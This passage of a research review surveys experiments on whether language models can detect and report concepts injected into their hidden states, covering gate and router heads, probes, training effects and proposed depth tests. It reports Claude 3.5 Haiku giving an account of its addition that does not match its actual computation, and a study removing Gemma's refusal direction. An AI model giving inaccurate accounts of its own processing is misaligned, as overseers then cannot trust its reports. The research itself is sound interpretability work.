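The model also had some access to which concept was injected. The researchers injected one of nine concepts and asked the model to pick it from a list. With the most favourable prompt, the answer readable at layer 62 was right for "programming" in 99.9% of cases and for "death" in 89%, but never for "cats" or "bread". Random vectors of the same size barely changed the model's answer to the question about an injection. In another control, however, injecting a concept also changed answers to some factual questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so part of the effect may be general uncertainty.

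In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models to locate an injected concept instead of answering yes or no. They showed a model ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the altered token. They read the answer from the first output position, so the model had to find the token in one forward pass. Guessing among the ten labels would give 10% accuracy. Qwen3-4B reached 54%, LLaMA 3.1 8B 44% and Gemma 3 12B 66%. These results come from the concepts, layers and injection strengths that had worked best in earlier trials.

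Two groups of attention heads, the units that an attention layer runs in parallel, produced these answers. In the middle layers, 32 "gate heads" influenced whether the model reported any change. One or two "router heads" in a slightly higher layer helped select the position. When the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one token with the router heads' outputs from an injection at a second token, the model usually named the second token. When they reset the gate heads to their normal outputs, the model mostly answered that nothing had changed, even if the router heads still carried the position.

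The router heads are in layer 24 of 36 in Qwen, layer 17 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 29 of 48 in Gemma, which leaves between a third and nearly half of the layers for producing the answer. The heads attended mainly to the token just after the altered one, so the information seems to move twice, first to that token and then to the end of the prompt. Even with both moves, a small model has more than enough layers to produce a one-word report, provided the state forms early enough for these heads to read it.

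### Detecting and naming

In the two-pass example above, the model first detected a state and then named it. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that detecting and naming rely on largely separate mechanisms. They injected concepts at layer 37 of Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers.

By default, a group of "gate" features in the later layers promotes the answer "No". The model detects an injected vector when features in the layers just above the injection, which the researchers call evidence carriers, respond to the vector and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates. The MLPs that matter most for detection are about 70% of the way through the model's layers. Naming the concept depends mainly on later layers.

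In the budget, s is 37 and recognition is well under way by about layer 43. That leaves around 19 layers for the answer, which is enough for detection in this setting. Naming the concept happens later in the network, but by the time the model has to produce the name, it has already written that it detects something, so it doesn't have to fit both steps into one pass.

The researchers also checked whether some concepts simply push the model towards "yes". If detection depended on a single direction in the space of hidden states, adding a vector and subtracting it could never both trigger detection. For pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, they tried both adding and subtracting the difference between the two concept vectors. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs, so a single direction can't explain the result. The result could still come from a general mechanism that responds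 to anything unusual, which Singh and colleagues would not count as introspection in a strong sense.

### Different reports at the same depth

Several experiments found large improvements in reports without adding layers or making the state form earlier, which suggests that depth is not the main obstacle.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues followed OLMo 3 32B through its training. The model read nine numbered sentences and had to say which one the researchers had altered by injecting a vector at layer 0. They also trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence from the hidden state at layer 24. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, but the model did no better than chance. The finished base model answered well with the same 64 layers.

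The table shows this change alongside two others. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's hidden states that leads it to refuse requests, because they suspected that training it not to claim to have thoughts had suppressed its reports. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added to the prompt a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states.

| Model | What changed | Measure | Before | After |
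|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | More training | Altered sentence named correctly | 11.1% | 89.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Refusal direction removed | Injections detected | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Explanation added to prompt | Probability of "yes" after injection | 0.3% | 39.9% |

False alarms also rose, but much less, from 0% to 7.3% in Gemma and from 0.2% to 0.8% in Qwen. All three models therefore had enough layers to produce many reports that they had failed to give.

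Detection also depends on the kind of training. In a related OLMo model, Macar and colleagues found that the base version claimed to detect an injection about as often without one as with one. Fine-tuning on example answers did not help. The model began to tell the two cases apart only after preference training, which teaches it to favour one of two answers.

The OLMo 3 results also show that accuracy can differ between injection layers without a shortage of depth. When Rubin and colleagues moved the injection from layer 0 to layer 6, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%, even though the model still had nearly sixty layers after the injection to compute an answer. They chose layer 0 because it worked best, and they give no mechanism for the drop.

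Finding a trace with a probe is also weak evidence that a model could report it. Even in a network with random weights, the probe found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. The architecture alone spreads traces of an injection to later tokens, but a model still has to learn to use them.

### Models that report nothing

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered a hidden state, an attention head or a learned feature and asked the model whether its computation had changed. In control runs, nothing had changed. Across 11,216 pairs, the probability that a model rated a real change higher than a control run was 0.5007, where 0.5 means guessing.

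On three of the models, Ferrara made the change at different depths between layers 8 and 31, and the depth made no difference. This is hard to interpret as evidence about the budget, because a model that never reports anything can't do worse when fewer layers remain after the change.

The follow-up tests are more useful. In the two models with calibrated interventions, a linear probe told real changes from sham ones with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. At the last layer before the output, it made no errors on new examples. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned to report such changes also classified all 100 real and all 100 sham cases correctly, although the injected directions were new to it. Because fine-tuning adds no layers, the model already had enough depth for a yes-or-no report on this kind of change, but it lacked a learned connection between the state and the answer.

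In Qwen2.5-7B, part of the signal reached the output through the model's confidence. The model gave the same answer every time, but it was less confident when there had been a real change. Its confidence separated real changes from sham ones with a score of 0.647.

Zou and colleagues' positive results probably differ from Ferrara's partly because Zou and colleagues selected concepts, layers and strengths that worked well. Their results are better evidence that models of this size can sometimes report changes to their processing, while Ferrara's is better evidence that the models don't normally do so.

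Extra layers don't guarantee a report either. The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes injecting concepts into a 126-layer model at several depths and many strengths. None of the model's responses met Lindsey's strict criteria, even though an injection at layer 70 left more layers after it than most of the open models above have in total.

### One route for reports and reasoning

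The best reason to expect a shared limit comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who found that the Jacobian-lens directions that carry the bridge in two-hop questions also carry what a model can report. J-space is their name for the part of a hidden state that a few of these directions can reproduce.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped this for "Rugby", the model named rugby instead. They then split concept vectors into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, as they had done with the bridges. The J-space part made up only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%. When they also stopped the remainder from changing the J-space in later layers, its effect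 disappeared.

Reports of injected thoughts followed the same pattern. Injecting the J-space part of a concept produced a report nearly as often as injecting the pure lens direction, while injecting the remainder rarely produced one, even at several times the strength. Reports also depended on a small number of attention heads that copy J-space content between tokens. Switching off the top 1% of these heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not.

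Reporting and multi-step reasoning therefore use the same representations in the same middle layers, which end at about 92% of the network's depth. The first result in the three-step calculation forms at about 71%. If an internal state forms that late, only about a fifth of the network remains before the final layers, which produce the next word, so a report that needs several more steps may not fit in the remaining layers.

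A shared route doesn't establish a shared limit, because a simple report may need far fewer steps than a two-hop question. To be reported, a state must also be in the right form as well as the right layers. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model the same passage, which called for an adjective next, after one of two questions. When asked to continue the text, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When asked for the part of speech, the word appeared at three positions in the passage. The model used the information in both cases but put it into a reportable form only when the question required it.

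A later question can't change the hidden states of earlier tokens. If nothing earlier in the prompt called for naming the part of speech, those states may hold that information only in the other form. Tokens after the question would then have to convert it, which takes additional layers above the one where it is stored, so the model may run out of layers before it can report the answer.

Models can sometimes do such a conversion and a further step in one pass. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the first letter of the number of characters in a line, the model answered "F" for a line of 46 characters. Numbers appeared in the lens although the answer contained none. When the researchers replaced the forties with the sixties, the answer changed to "S". The character count describes the text, not the model, but a two-hop self-report involves the same steps, from an internal value to a word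 and from the word to a letter.

### How Claude says it adds

The best-known mismatch between a model's computation and its description of that computation comes from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also traced the route from Dallas to Austin. The model added 36 and 59 using parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

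Dehaene and Naccache compare such cases to the way people often invent explanations of their own mental processes. They write that human introspection is largely limited to slow, serial computations. Haiku's two paths run in parallel, and neither matches a step that a person would normally describe.

A shortage of layers is not a convincing explanation here. Haiku wrote its description over many tokens, so it had many passes in which to read the stored states from the addition, except those in the highest layers. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to add by predicting sums and to explain addition by predicting explanations, and nothing in that training required the two to match. The training text contained many explanations of how to carry the 1 but very few descriptions of the method the model uses. The features that handle the last digit may also be in a form that the model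 can use for arithmetic but can't put into words.

### Giving a report more depth

None of these experiments changes the number of layers while keeping the training and the injected state the same, and none uses back-patching during a self-report. A shared depth limit remains plausible but untested. A model may also fail to report a state because of its training or the form of the state.

Moving an injection to a different layer, as Lindsey did, changes the vector and the processing applied to it as well as the remaining depth, so it doesn't isolate the effect of depth. A looped transformer would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could train one to work with a varying number of loops, inject the same concept at the same point, and vary only how many loops follow. If reports fail for lack of depth, extra loops should help most when the state forms late, and the model should name the right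 concept more often, not just say "yes" more often.

Back-patching could test ordinary transformers with the ten-token task of Zou and colleagues. A concept injected above the layer with the router heads comes too late for those heads to detect it. Researchers could inject a concept there, copy the altered hidden state into a layer below the router heads, and run the model again. They would need to choose the two layers in advance and compare the result with that of copying the state forwards. If the model then names the right token, the state was reportable but had formed too late. If it still can't, even though an ordinary injection in that lower layer works, the copied state is probably in a form those heads can't use.
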